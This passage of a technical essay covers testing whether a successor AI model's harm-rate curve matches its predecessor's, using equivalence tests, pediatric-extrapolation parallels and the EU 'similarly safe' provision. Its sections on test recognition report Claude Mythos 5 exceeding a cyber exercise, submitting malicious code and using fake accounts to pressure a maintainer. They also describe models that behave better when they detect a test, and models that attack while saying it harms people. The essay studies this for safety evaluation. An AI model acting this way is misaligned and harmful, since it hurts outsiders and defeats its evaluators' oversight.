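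Keeping the flat prior and lowering the posterior threshold from 0.95 to about 0.89 would have the same effect, because at a single level a prior only moves the cutoff, as in the example from Kopp-Schneider and colleagues. A prior worth 16 prompts, roughly the value calculated earlier from past model updates, moves the cutoff by one answer, to 85. With a two-part prior like that of Cai and colleagues, the shift would depend on the weight and on how vague the second part is.

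A fitted logistic curve could increase the test's power without favoring the predecessor. For successor A, it would reduce the standard error from 1.06 to 0.58 points at level 2 and from 1.50 to 0.79 at level 3. At level 4, where more precision is needed most, the standard error would fall only from 1.99 to 1.80, because that level is at the end of the curve and the lower levels produce too few harmful answers to add much information about it.

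The gain is real only if the successor's curve is logistic. Suppose a successor matches the predecessor at levels 0 to 3, but its harm rate at level 4 is 25.8%, 6 points above the predecessor's. The best-fitting logistic curve underestimates this rate at 24.7%, an increase of 4.9 points. With enough data, the fitted-curve test would therefore pass the successor even though it exceeds the margin, while the level-by-level test would fail it. *Overcoming model uncertainty* (2024) averages over several candidate formulas instead of relying on one, which helps only if at least one of them can fit the jump.

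*Equivalence tests for binary efficacy-toxicity responses* (Möllenhoff, Dette and Bretz, 2019) provides a ready-made test for developers who want to fit curves. It adapts the bootstrap test by Dette and colleagues to yes-or-no outcomes and allows for uncertainty in both curves. The test is two-sided, so a developer interested only in increases in harm would have to change it. The developer should also choose a different margin. Möllenhoff and colleagues consider 10 to 20 percentage points reasonable for comparing drugs, but a 20-point margin would allow the harm rate at level 4 to double.

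### What to show a reviewer

A reviewer should be able to see the result at every level next to the average. The table shows hypothetical results for successor B, with 400 prompts per level for each model and counts close to those expected. It allows for uncertainty in both curves.

| Level | Predecessor's harmful answers | Successor's harmful answers | Change in points | Upper 95% limit for the change | Probability that the increase is below 5 points | Result |
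|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.3 | Over 0.999 | Pass |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.0 | Over 0.999 | Pass |
| 2 | 19 | 11 | −2.0 | 0.2 | Over 0.999 | Pass |
| 3 | 40 | 36 | −1.0 | 2.4 | 0.998 | Pass |
| 4 | 79 | 107 | +7.0 | 11.9 | 0.25 | Fail |
| All | 151 | 158 | +0.4 | 1.7 | Over 0.999 | Not part of the rule |

A reviewer who disagrees with the 5-point margin can use the one-sided upper limits to apply a different one. B would need a margin of about 12 points to pass every level. The probability at level 4 is 0.25 instead of 0.17 because the predecessor's true rate may be higher than its measured rate.

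The table needs supporting information, and Singh proposes a five-line standard for claims that two models are equivalent: declare a margin, run a paired equivalence test, report how many individual results changed as well as the net difference, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the result for every test item. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with item-by-item results for the tasks the claim relied on, although three sources released them for other tasks.

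For a harm-rate curve, the developer should also report the simulated error rates, the number of separate requests behind the 400 prompts, and the date when it fixed the margin. Sharing each prompt's result, even without the text of dangerous prompts, would let a reviewer recalculate the table and check whether related prompts had made the standard errors too small.

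## When a passed test does not justify the transfer

A developer whose successor model passes a whole-curve test still has to argue from the pass to a conclusion, for example that specialists would find about as many harmful answers in the new model as they found in the old one. That argument needs four premises:

1. The two models' curves really are similar over the tested interval.
2. The test conditions represent the way people will use the model.
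3. The curve tracks the result that the developer wants to carry over.
4. Nothing else that affects that result has changed.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers who discuss transferring results between settings usually list threats, or things that could go wrong, and seldom state the assumptions that would make the transfer legitimate. They suggest that listing threats makes an author look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. But readers can check an assumption only if it is stated.

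### The record in pediatric medicine

The earlier count of 20 out of 86 pediatric trials leading to no approved use comes from *Exposure Matching for Extrapolation of Efficacy in Pediatric Drug Development* (Mulugeta, Barrett and colleagues, 2016). The paper reviews trials of 31 drugs that companies submitted to FDA between 1998 and 2012. The companies chose doses to give children the same drug levels in the blood as adults, and relied wholly or partly on evidence from adults that the drugs work.

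This is not a 23% failure rate. The count includes trials that left only part of the group studied without an approved use. In 13 of the 20, the trial either did not evaluate efficacy well enough or did not show it. In the other seven, researchers could not establish a dose or had enrolled too few children. For example, the HIV drug nelfinavir was not approved for children under 2 because none of the doses studied reliably gave them the exposure that works in adults. This leaves open whether they would have responded like adults at that exposure.

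We also can't tell from the count how often a passed similarity test leads to a wrong conclusion. These trials compared blood levels rather than response curves, and FDA's reviews mention a preset acceptance range for only seven of the 86. The true number may be a little higher, since two of the eight study protocols that Mulugeta and colleagues could check contained criteria missing from the reviews.

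Approvals are no better a measure of success. When regulators accept adult evidence that a drug works, companies usually don't run the full pediatric trial that could show it doesn't work in children. An earlier FDA review, which Mulugeta and colleagues cite, found that 61% of 137 products that used extrapolation gained a new pediatric use, compared with 34% of 29 products that did not. Companies may extrapolate where they understand the disease better, and approval takes less evidence when they extrapolate. More than half of the 31 drugs were antivirals, which act on the virus rather than the patient, so the record may be better than it would be for other kinds of drug.

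The review is more informative about whether children's exposures matched adults', and often they did not. In 18 of the 66 trials that led to an approved use, the approved dose differed from the one studied, mostly because FDA reviewers judged that the exposures did not match. Average total exposure in children ranged from 0.36 to 3.6 times the adult value.

### How often a pass is wrong

The share of passes that are wrong depends partly on how many unacceptable successors developers test, so it can differ from 5% even when the type I error rate is 5%. Suppose 30 of every 100 successors are at the margin and 70 are similar to their predecessors. With the darunavir design's type I error rate of 16.5% and power of 70.5%, about 5 of the 30 and 49 of the 70 would pass, so about 9% of passes would be wrong.

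Testing several versions makes a false pass much more likely. If a developer tests ten candidate versions that are all at the margin, a test with a 5% error rate will pass at least one of them about 40% of the time. The developer can fix this by testing the chosen version again on new prompts and counting only the second result.

Even a correct pass doesn't show that either model is safe. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a hypothetical test of 100 items, ten of which have a high expected loss both before and after a change. Every measure of change is zero, even though the ten serious failures remain.

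### Models that recognize a test

A language model may behave differently when it detects a test, so its measured curve may not represent its behavior in use. Drug clearance doesn't pose this problem, because the liver clears a drug the same way inside a trial as outside it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who was not involved in the exercise, into accepting it.

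Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then studied the problem in 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has an assigned target and has already failed to break into it. They counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they did not try this in the other runs.

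| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
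| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, but they were also much more likely to write that the exercise might be a test of alignment (whether a model acts as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the drop.

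A simple formula shows why both explanations fit:

measured harm rate = (1 − q) × u + q × r

Here q is the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, u is its harm rate when it doesn't, and r is its harm rate when it does. A fall in u is a real improvement. If r is lower than u, a rise in q also lowers the measured rate, but it doesn't change how the model behaves in use. If u stays at 60% and r is zero, the measured rate is 59% when the model recognizes 2% of tests, 30% when it recognizes half, and 1.2% when it recognizes 98%.

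Opus 5 would have to recognize almost all the tests for recognition to explain the whole drop from 60% to 1%. But even partial recognition could make the measured rate much too low. If Opus 5 recognized 80% of the tests and never attacked in those, its measured 1% would mean a rate of 5% in the others.

Two models can also pass with a measured gap of zero but differ in real use, because they recognize tests at different rates. Suppose a predecessor recognizes 10% of tests, its successor recognizes 50%, and neither does harm in a test it recognizes. Suppose also that each behaves in real use as it does in tests it doesn't recognize. If both have a measured harm rate of 9%, the predecessor's harm rate in real use is 10% and the successor's is 18%.

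Correcting for this would require knowing q, which is hard to measure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that written mentions of a test give only a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Asking the model gives a different number. When the AISI researchers asked Mythos 5 afterward what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers named alignment testing as at least part of the purpose, but the question may have prompted some of those answers.

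Even the direction of the error can vary. A model that reasons as if its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely, which would make its measured attack rate too high. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing models' awareness of tests altered their safety-related behavior by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model.

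More realistic tests would help most. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated research work inside an AI company. The models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, could not reliably distinguish the simulated runs from real deployment data. Those two models are now several versions old, and a developer would have to repeat the check on each successor because a newer model may be able to make the distinction even if its predecessor could not.

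### Users who adapt

Users decide how hard to press a model, whereas a doctor sets a child's dose. Users can also change their approach once they learn what works, so a realistic test of today's use may not represent use six months after release.

In the earlier example of repeated attempts, the predecessor gave at least one harmful answer to 31% of requests within 10 attempts and to 60% within 50. Suppose its successor has the same curve but costs less to run, so attackers make 50 attempts instead of 10. The share of requests that get a harmful answer nearly doubles, even though the curves are identical.

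A developer can prepare for an increase in attempts by testing with far more attempts than current use involves, and can check usage records after release. New kinds of use are harder to prepare for. A model that can work alone for a day will receive tasks that nobody gave its predecessor, and these tasks may not fall anywhere on the axis used in the earlier tests.

### Harm that the curve does not measure

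A curve can represent use well and still not track the result the developer wants to transfer. Järviniemi and colleagues found a clear example when they replayed the July incident. They stopped the original run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced its history with a summary, as software for long tasks routinely does. They then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some replays they let the model continue in a simulated environment, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

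A refusal curve from a chat product is poor evidence about what the same model will do as an agent. With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every observed replay. It attacked in 3 of 25 replays even when the summary also contained a section telling it not to. As the number of additions increases, the curve for the model's answers rises steeply while the curve for its actions stays flat. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked even where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

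Two models can also have the same harm rate for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered malicious code in any run, so with enough runs they would pass a similarity test against each other. But Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical barriers. A more capable model might get past those barriers. OpenAI's two newer models in the study attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may explain part of the increase.

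Capability matters in a chat product too, because a harmful answer from a better model may be more useful. Suppose an old model and its successor have identical harm-rate curves, and both give harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests. If one in 20 of the old model's harmful answers is good enough to act on, compared with one in four of the new model's, then 10,000 dangerous requests produce 10 usable answers from the old model and 50 from the new one.

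The developer can grade how useful each harmful answer is and set a separate margin for the useful ones. For a subject such as biology, this grading requires experts, whose time the transfer was meant to save.

### Two good inferences that do not join

Suppose the developer has solid evidence for two claims. The successor's curve is similar to the predecessor's, and in earlier models the curve predicted what specialists found. It seems to follow that specialists would find about the same in the successor. Reynolds explains why it may not. Writing Warr(C) for "there is enough evidence for inference C", and C₂ ∘ C₁ for C₁ followed by C₂, the principle is:

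Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

The chain can fail if the end of the first inference does not match the start of the second. Reynolds describes each end of an inference by the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If the two differ on any of these, someone has to supply evidence that bridges the difference.

Reynolds gives an invented example from legal research. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own texts. These two results do not show that the product's final memos are sound, because neither study measured omissions. If the product overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests, that share of its memos will be defective. A developer would make the same mistake by combining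 a curve from a text-only chat with the results of specialists' attacks on a version that can use tools.

The chain can also fail when the two inferences match on all five points. Suppose that across several systems, a benchmark score predicts how often drafts contain defects, and that lawyers catch 90% of the defects in drafts from the same systems. If high-scoring systems mostly omit cases and low-scoring ones mostly invent citations, which are easier to spot, the 90% overstates how well review works for the best systems. The correct calculation is:

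P(final outcome | score) = Σ P(final outcome | draft outcome, score) × P(draft outcome | score)

The sum is over the possible draft outcomes. The study of lawyers provides only P(final outcome | draft outcome), which is not conditioned on the score. Using it is safe if the score gives no further information about whether review succeeds once the draft outcome is known.

Transferring a result on the basis of a similarity test assumes that, once the curve is known, the model version gives no further information about what specialists would find. This assumption could fail if a model recognizes tests. Suppose specialists succeeded on about half as many requests as the automated attack did in five earlier models. The successor's curve reaches 20%, so the developer expects specialists to succeed on 10%. But if the successor recognizes half of the automated attacks as tests and refuses those, its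 curve would have reached 40% without that recognition. Specialists whose attacks it doesn't recognize would then succeed on 20% of requests.

Reynolds accepts that existing theories of test validity already allow for such assumptions. The problem is mostly practical: different teams produce the two studies, someone else combines them later, and nobody is responsible for checking that the combination is valid.

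### What causal diagrams add

Pearl and Bareinboim offer a method for finding such gaps before anyone collects data. They draw a "selection diagram", with arrows from causes to effects and a marker on each variable that may behave differently in the two populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the variable behaves the same way in both. Formal rules then determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the result in the target population. If they are, the rules produce a "transport formula", which specifies what to take from each study and how to combine it (*The Do-Calculus Revisited*, 2012). *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) includes diagrams for which no such formula exists.

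Rogers, Johnston and Wiens (2024), in *Formalizing “Similarity” in Pediatric Extrapolation Plans using Causal Selection Diagrams*, applied the method to children's medicines. In their simplest diagram, dose and body weight determine exposure, and exposure determines response. Children have different body weights from adults, but there is no marker on response, so a child and an adult with the same exposure should respond alike. In simplified form, the transport formula is:

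P_child(response | dose) = Σ P_adult(response | exposure) × P_child(exposure | dose)

The sum runs over all exposures. The first factor comes from adult trials, and the second comes from a study of blood levels in children. The formula also assumes that the dose affects response only through exposure, and that no hidden factor influences both exposure and response.

If researchers cannot defend leaving the marker off response, they can look for a biomarker, a measurement that lies closer to the response than exposure does. They measure the biomarker in children and use adult data only for the last step, from biomarker to response.

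An AI harm-rate curve plays the same role as that biomarker. The developer measures the curve in the successor and relies on older models only for the relationship between the curve and the specialists' result. This is valid if the change of model affects the specialists' result only through the curve. More useful harmful answers and better test recognition can both affect that result in other ways. Drawing the diagram shows the developer what else to measure. If usefulness may have changed, the developer can measure it in the successor too instead of assuming it hasn't.

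Pearl and Bareinboim say that causal assumptions cannot be deduced from nonexperimental data, so someone has to defend each missing marker in the diagram on other grounds. Rogers and colleagues point out that a marker is either present or absent, while evidence of similarity comes in degrees. They suggest a Bayesian prior that gives the diagram partial credence, which is also the purpose of the two-part prior in the darunavir design. For a successor with substantially different training, almost every variable would need a marker, and very little could be transferred.

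### Drift over several releases

A developer who releases models regularly may compare each one with the last. Suppose the first model has a harm rate of 5% and each later release is 4 percentage points worse than the one before. With a 5-point margin, every release passes, but after five more releases the rate is 25%, a rise of 20 points. In noninferiority trials, this problem is called "biocreep". A slightly worse drug becomes the standard treatment, and the next drug only has to be almost as good as that one.

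Larger tests make this kind of drift more likely to pass. With 400 prompts per release and the previous rate known exactly, each of these releases would pass 11% to 17% of the time, and all five would pass less than once in 10,000 tries. With 21,000 prompts, all five would pass about 90% of the time, because a large test can confirm that a 4-point change is within the 5-point margin.

A margin that depends on the previous rate also allows drift. The rule suggested earlier caps the new rate at double the old rate or the old rate plus 5 points, whichever is lower. Applied repeatedly, it would allow a rate of 1% to rise to 2%, 4%, 8%, 13% and then 18%.

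The developer can stop the drift by comparing every release with the same original model, as well as with the previous release. In the example, the second release would have a harm rate of 13% and the original 5%, a difference that exceeds the margin. The developer should keep the original model's weights as well as its answers, because a new attack method can't be tried on saved answers.

Drift also affects the transferred result. If specialists tested only the first model in a chain, a claim about the sixth depends on five transfers. Even if each transfer independently had a 90% chance of being right, all five would be right only 59% of the time. Reynolds warns against resetting uncertainty at each transfer. A developer should transfer a result only from the model the specialists tested.

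### Why biology gives firmer grounds

In pediatric extrapolation, regulators ask whether the disease and the pharmacology are similar, as well as the response curve. Pharmacologists can often answer because they know a good deal about how children's bodies mature. According to *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling*, the kidneys' filtering rate, adjusted for body size, approaches adult values by age 1 to 2, and the activity of CYP3A4, an important drug-metabolizing enzyme, generally does too. From about age 2, the body clears many drugs at a rate roughly proportional to body weight raised to the power 0.75. A 35-kilogram child would therefore clear such a drug about 59% as fast as a 70-kilogram adult.

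With this knowledge, researchers can predict where extrapolation will be weak. They expect it to be less reliable for a newborn than for a ten-year-old, and nelfinavir's failure in children under 2 fits that expectation. Nobody has a comparable account of how one AI model differs from the next, or can predict which kinds of request a model will handle differently after a new round of training.

Shared weights are the closest counterpart. When a developer puts the same model into a new product, any lasting difference in behavior must come from the software, instructions and users around it. Those can change behavior a great deal. GLM-5.3's failure rate, for example, rose from 28% to 77% in different coding software. A compressed or lightly fine-tuned copy keeps most of what the original learned, but some of its answers change.

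A shared architecture is much weaker evidence for a transfer, because architecture determines how a model computes, while its behavior depends mainly on what it learned. Shared training data and methods are somewhat better evidence, but Reynolds cautions that they can make two models' results statistically dependent without preserving behavior. No one could have predicted from the family name that attacks would drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, whether training or test recognition caused the drop.

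Evidence from inside the model might eventually help justify a transfer, as biological evidence does in medicine. Researchers can "steer" a model by changing its internal activity while it runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning that it was in a test, and in some cases this made harmful actions more likely. A developer could measure both models' curves with and without such steering. If neither curve changed much, test recognition would be a less likely explanation for a pass.

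Researchers have also tested steering in a case where they knew the right answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model toward deployment reduced the hints. This supports the method, but on a behavior the researchers had trained into the model, and one such experiment addresses only one possible cause. By contrast, pharmacologists know the main way darunavir works in any patient, because it blocks an enzyme that belongs to the virus.

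Developers have some advantages over pharmacologists, since testing is inexpensive and they can consult records of exactly what they changed in training. But neither advantage shows that the curve still predicts the result that is expensive to measure. For a newly trained model, the only evidence that it does may be a few earlier models in which the curve and that result happened to agree.

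## What to do after a pass or a failure

A failure can mean either that the successor is too different or that the test was too small to tell. It therefore helps to sort test outcomes into three groups before deciding what to do with the old evaluation results. The thresholds here suit the five-level test in the worked example.

| Result | What the data show | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
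| Similar | At every level, the probability that the increase is below the margin is above 0.95 | Reuse the named result for the named product |
| Different | At one or more levels, the probability that the increase is above the margin is above 0.99 | Repeat the expensive evaluation in full |
| Unclear | Neither | Collect more data or run a smaller new study, and reuse nothing yet |

The threshold for showing a difference is stricter because a difference at any one level is enough. With a threshold of 0.95, a successor exactly at the margin at all five levels would have about a 23% chance of a false finding of difference. A threshold of 0.99 reduces that chance to about 5%. The threshold for similarity needs no correction because the successor must pass at every level.

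Successor B from the worked example failed, but its result is unclear because the probability that its true increase at level 4 exceeds the margin is only 0.75. We would need about 8,000 prompts per model at that level to have an 80% chance of showing that B is over the margin. Running that many is rarely worthwhile, since an unclear result already rules out reuse.

### Why an unclear result is not a pass

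Treating unclear results as passes would make a model more likely to pass when the test is smaller, which is also the problem with relying on "no significant difference". Suppose a successor is 10 points worse than its predecessor at level 4, twice the margin, and unchanged elsewhere. A developer who reused old results unless the test showed a difference would reuse them about 75% of the time with 400 prompts per level for each model, and about 93% of the time with 100. If unclear results don't count as passes, this successor passes less than 1% of the time with either number of prompts.

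The easiest response to an unclear result is usually to run more prompts at the levels that fell short. But a second attempt gives an unacceptable successor another chance to pass. If the developer adds 400 prompts to the first 400 and tests all 800, the type I error rate at that level rises from 5% to about 8%. The developer can keep the rate near 5% by planning both tests in advance and requiring a probability of about 0.97 each time.

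The developer can also run a smaller version of the expensive study. In the earlier invented example, specialists obtained harmful answers to 4 of 60 requests from model A. If they succeed on at most 2 of 30 requests with model B, the result rules out a success rate of 20% or more at the 5% level. If model B's true success rate were 6.7%, the rate observed for model A, it would meet this standard about two-thirds of the time. The conclusion is weaker than "about the same as model A", but it is based on testing model B directly and does not depend on the curve.

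If the test shows a difference, specialists should evaluate the successor again, starting with the conditions where the curves diverge. Results that depend on other curves may still carry over. A rise in harmful answers about weapons, for example, need not invalidate an earlier study of privacy.

After a pass, the developer should still report that the specialists tested model A, and when, so that nobody mistakes the transferred result for a direct one.

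### The EU provision on "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", such as helping people build weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet those duties. Companies that sign the code can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

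The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time. To serve as a safe reference model, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or the company has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules.
2. The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
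3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or below the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
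3. There are no known differences, for example in architecture, tools or safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and no other grounds to think it is higher.

Under the code, a model that qualifies for a given risk does not need evaluation by independent outside experts for that risk. The company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study the model after release, or publish a summary of the model's safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the six-monthly updates to that report. It must still run its own evaluations and explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions.

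The code requires companies to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but it lets them decide how wide and sets no error rate. Samwald and colleagues mention sample size and statistical power as ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but give no required level for either.

Some tolerance is unavoidable, because an identical successor would score slightly higher on about half its benchmarks by chance. But if the tolerance is "within a negligible margin of error", a company could call an increase negligible just because its test is too imprecise to distinguish the increase from zero. Suppose a successor scores 52% on a 100-question benchmark and the reference scores 50%. If their errors are independent, the data are compatible with a true increase of nearly 14 points.

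### The provision in 2026

The code remains voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, with xAI signing only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof.

Enforcement of the underlying law began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

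Outsiders will find it hard to tell how often companies use the provision, or on what grounds, because the justification goes to the AI Office and companies don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. The rule for fine-tuned and compressed models in OpenAI's 2025 framework is a public example of similar reasoning.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might put the provision into practice. In the draft by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a hypothetical developer runs lighter tests to confirm that a similar model "remains within established bounds", but still fully assesses any risk for which the model is not similar. The draft repeats the phrase "negligible margin of error" and, like the provision, does not give a number for it.

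### What a whole-curve test would add

A whole-curve test would give the benchmark condition a stated margin and a known error rate. It would also cover a range, such as 1 to 100 attempts per request, and so could detect differences that a single score might not show. The AI Office could then check the company's claim against a rule fixed in advance.

However, a harm-rate curve might not count as the required benchmark. Two unofficial web copies of the code, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* and Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), specify benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The official text refers only to "relevant" benchmarks, but later discusses increases in capability. A refusal curve measures willingness rather than capability, so the company would also need capability tests, and could apply the same kind of equivalence test to those scores.

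The other conditions depend on judgment. No curve can rule out new ways for harm to happen, or show that changes to the architecture or tools are harmless or that the reference model's risks were acceptable. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, so similarity to it may be weak evidence of safety.

A new flagship model will often fail the benchmark condition because it is more capable than the last one, so the provision is better suited to a smaller or cheaper model that a company releases later. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the code, the speaker calls the provision "pretty broad ranging" and gives it as one reason the code focuses on the most advanced models.

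### Version comparisons in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes templates for writing one. Each template has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

For updates, they offer a "marginal" claim that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant tests. This is useful when nobody can say how safe the system is in absolute terms. It rests on a comparative argument, and one of their examples is that a system's error rate "is not higher than that of the human baseline at 95% confidence".

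That wording needs a margin. Read strictly, it requires the developer to show that the error rate is below the baseline, and a system exactly as good as the baseline would pass only 5% of the time. It could also mean only that the test found no significant increase, which is usually the result when the test is small enough. "Less than 2 points higher, at 95% confidence" would avoid both problems.

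Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments and found that comparative claims often omit such thresholds. Many also omit how well the baseline's safety was established.

The review also found that many safety cases did not state how recent their evidence was, and that at most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring of the system in use. Lee and colleagues argue that fine-tuning, retraining and new tools invalidate evidence gathered before the change. Their templates therefore require the writer to name the baseline, any thresholds, quality criteria for the evidence, and the events that trigger a new check.

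For the invented models A and B, an entry might look like this:

- **Claim:** In the current chat product, specialists would succeed against model B about as often as they did against model A.
- **Argument:** The curves are similar, and in five earlier models the curve predicted the specialists' results.
- **Evidence:** The test results for both models, with dates, and the specialists' report on model A.
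- **Expires when:** Model B, its tools, its filters or its standing instructions change, or a new attack makes the old curve out of date.

### When to test again

Companies that sign the EU code must list the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold, and must update their report when something materially undermines that justification. Samwald and colleagues' examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, new kinds of use, serious incidents, and better evaluation methods. If a company makes a deliberate change that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

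METR's example adds earlier checkpoints during development. The hypothetical company runs lighter tests each time effective computing power doubles, after each phase of later training, and before it gives the model new tools or more people access. The same approach works for a transferred result:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Any new training, including fine-tuning | Measure the whole curve again on new prompts |
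| New tools or more computing power per answer | Measure the curve with them, and repeat the specialists' study if they tested without them |
| New standing instructions or filters | Measure the curve again with the new setup |
| A new attack method | Try it on both the reference and the current model |
| Users making more attempts | Extend the tested interval |
| A serious incident | Stop relying on the transfer until someone has found the cause |

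The code counts a reference model and the models compared with it as "similar models", and a serious incident involving one can be grounds for updating the report on another. If a reference model loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time to leave a model in use based on a failed comparison, although the separate duty to update the report may require the company to act sooner.

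To prevent gradual drift, each new release should pass the similarity test against the original model as well as the previous release. The comparison with the previous release shows whether earlier safety gains have been lost. For example, if the harm rate was 20% for the original, 8% for the previous release and 18% for the new one, the new model is safer than the original but 10 percentage points worse than the previous release.

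Lee and colleagues note that developers can update their models without notice, so a company that builds on another developer's model may not know when the model changes. The company should use a fixed version where the developer offers one, and otherwise rerun a saved set of prompts on a schedule.

Monitoring after release can detect changes that the company did not make, such as new ways of attacking the model. Suppose the harm rate was 1% before release, and each month people review a random sample of 1,000 requests of the tested kind. Sixteen or more harmful answers would be good evidence that the rate has risen, since a count that high would occur in only about one month in 20 if the true rate were still 1%. Twelve or fewer would rule out a doubling at the 5% level. A count of 13 to 15 would be unclear, and the company should review more requests before deciding that nothing has changed.
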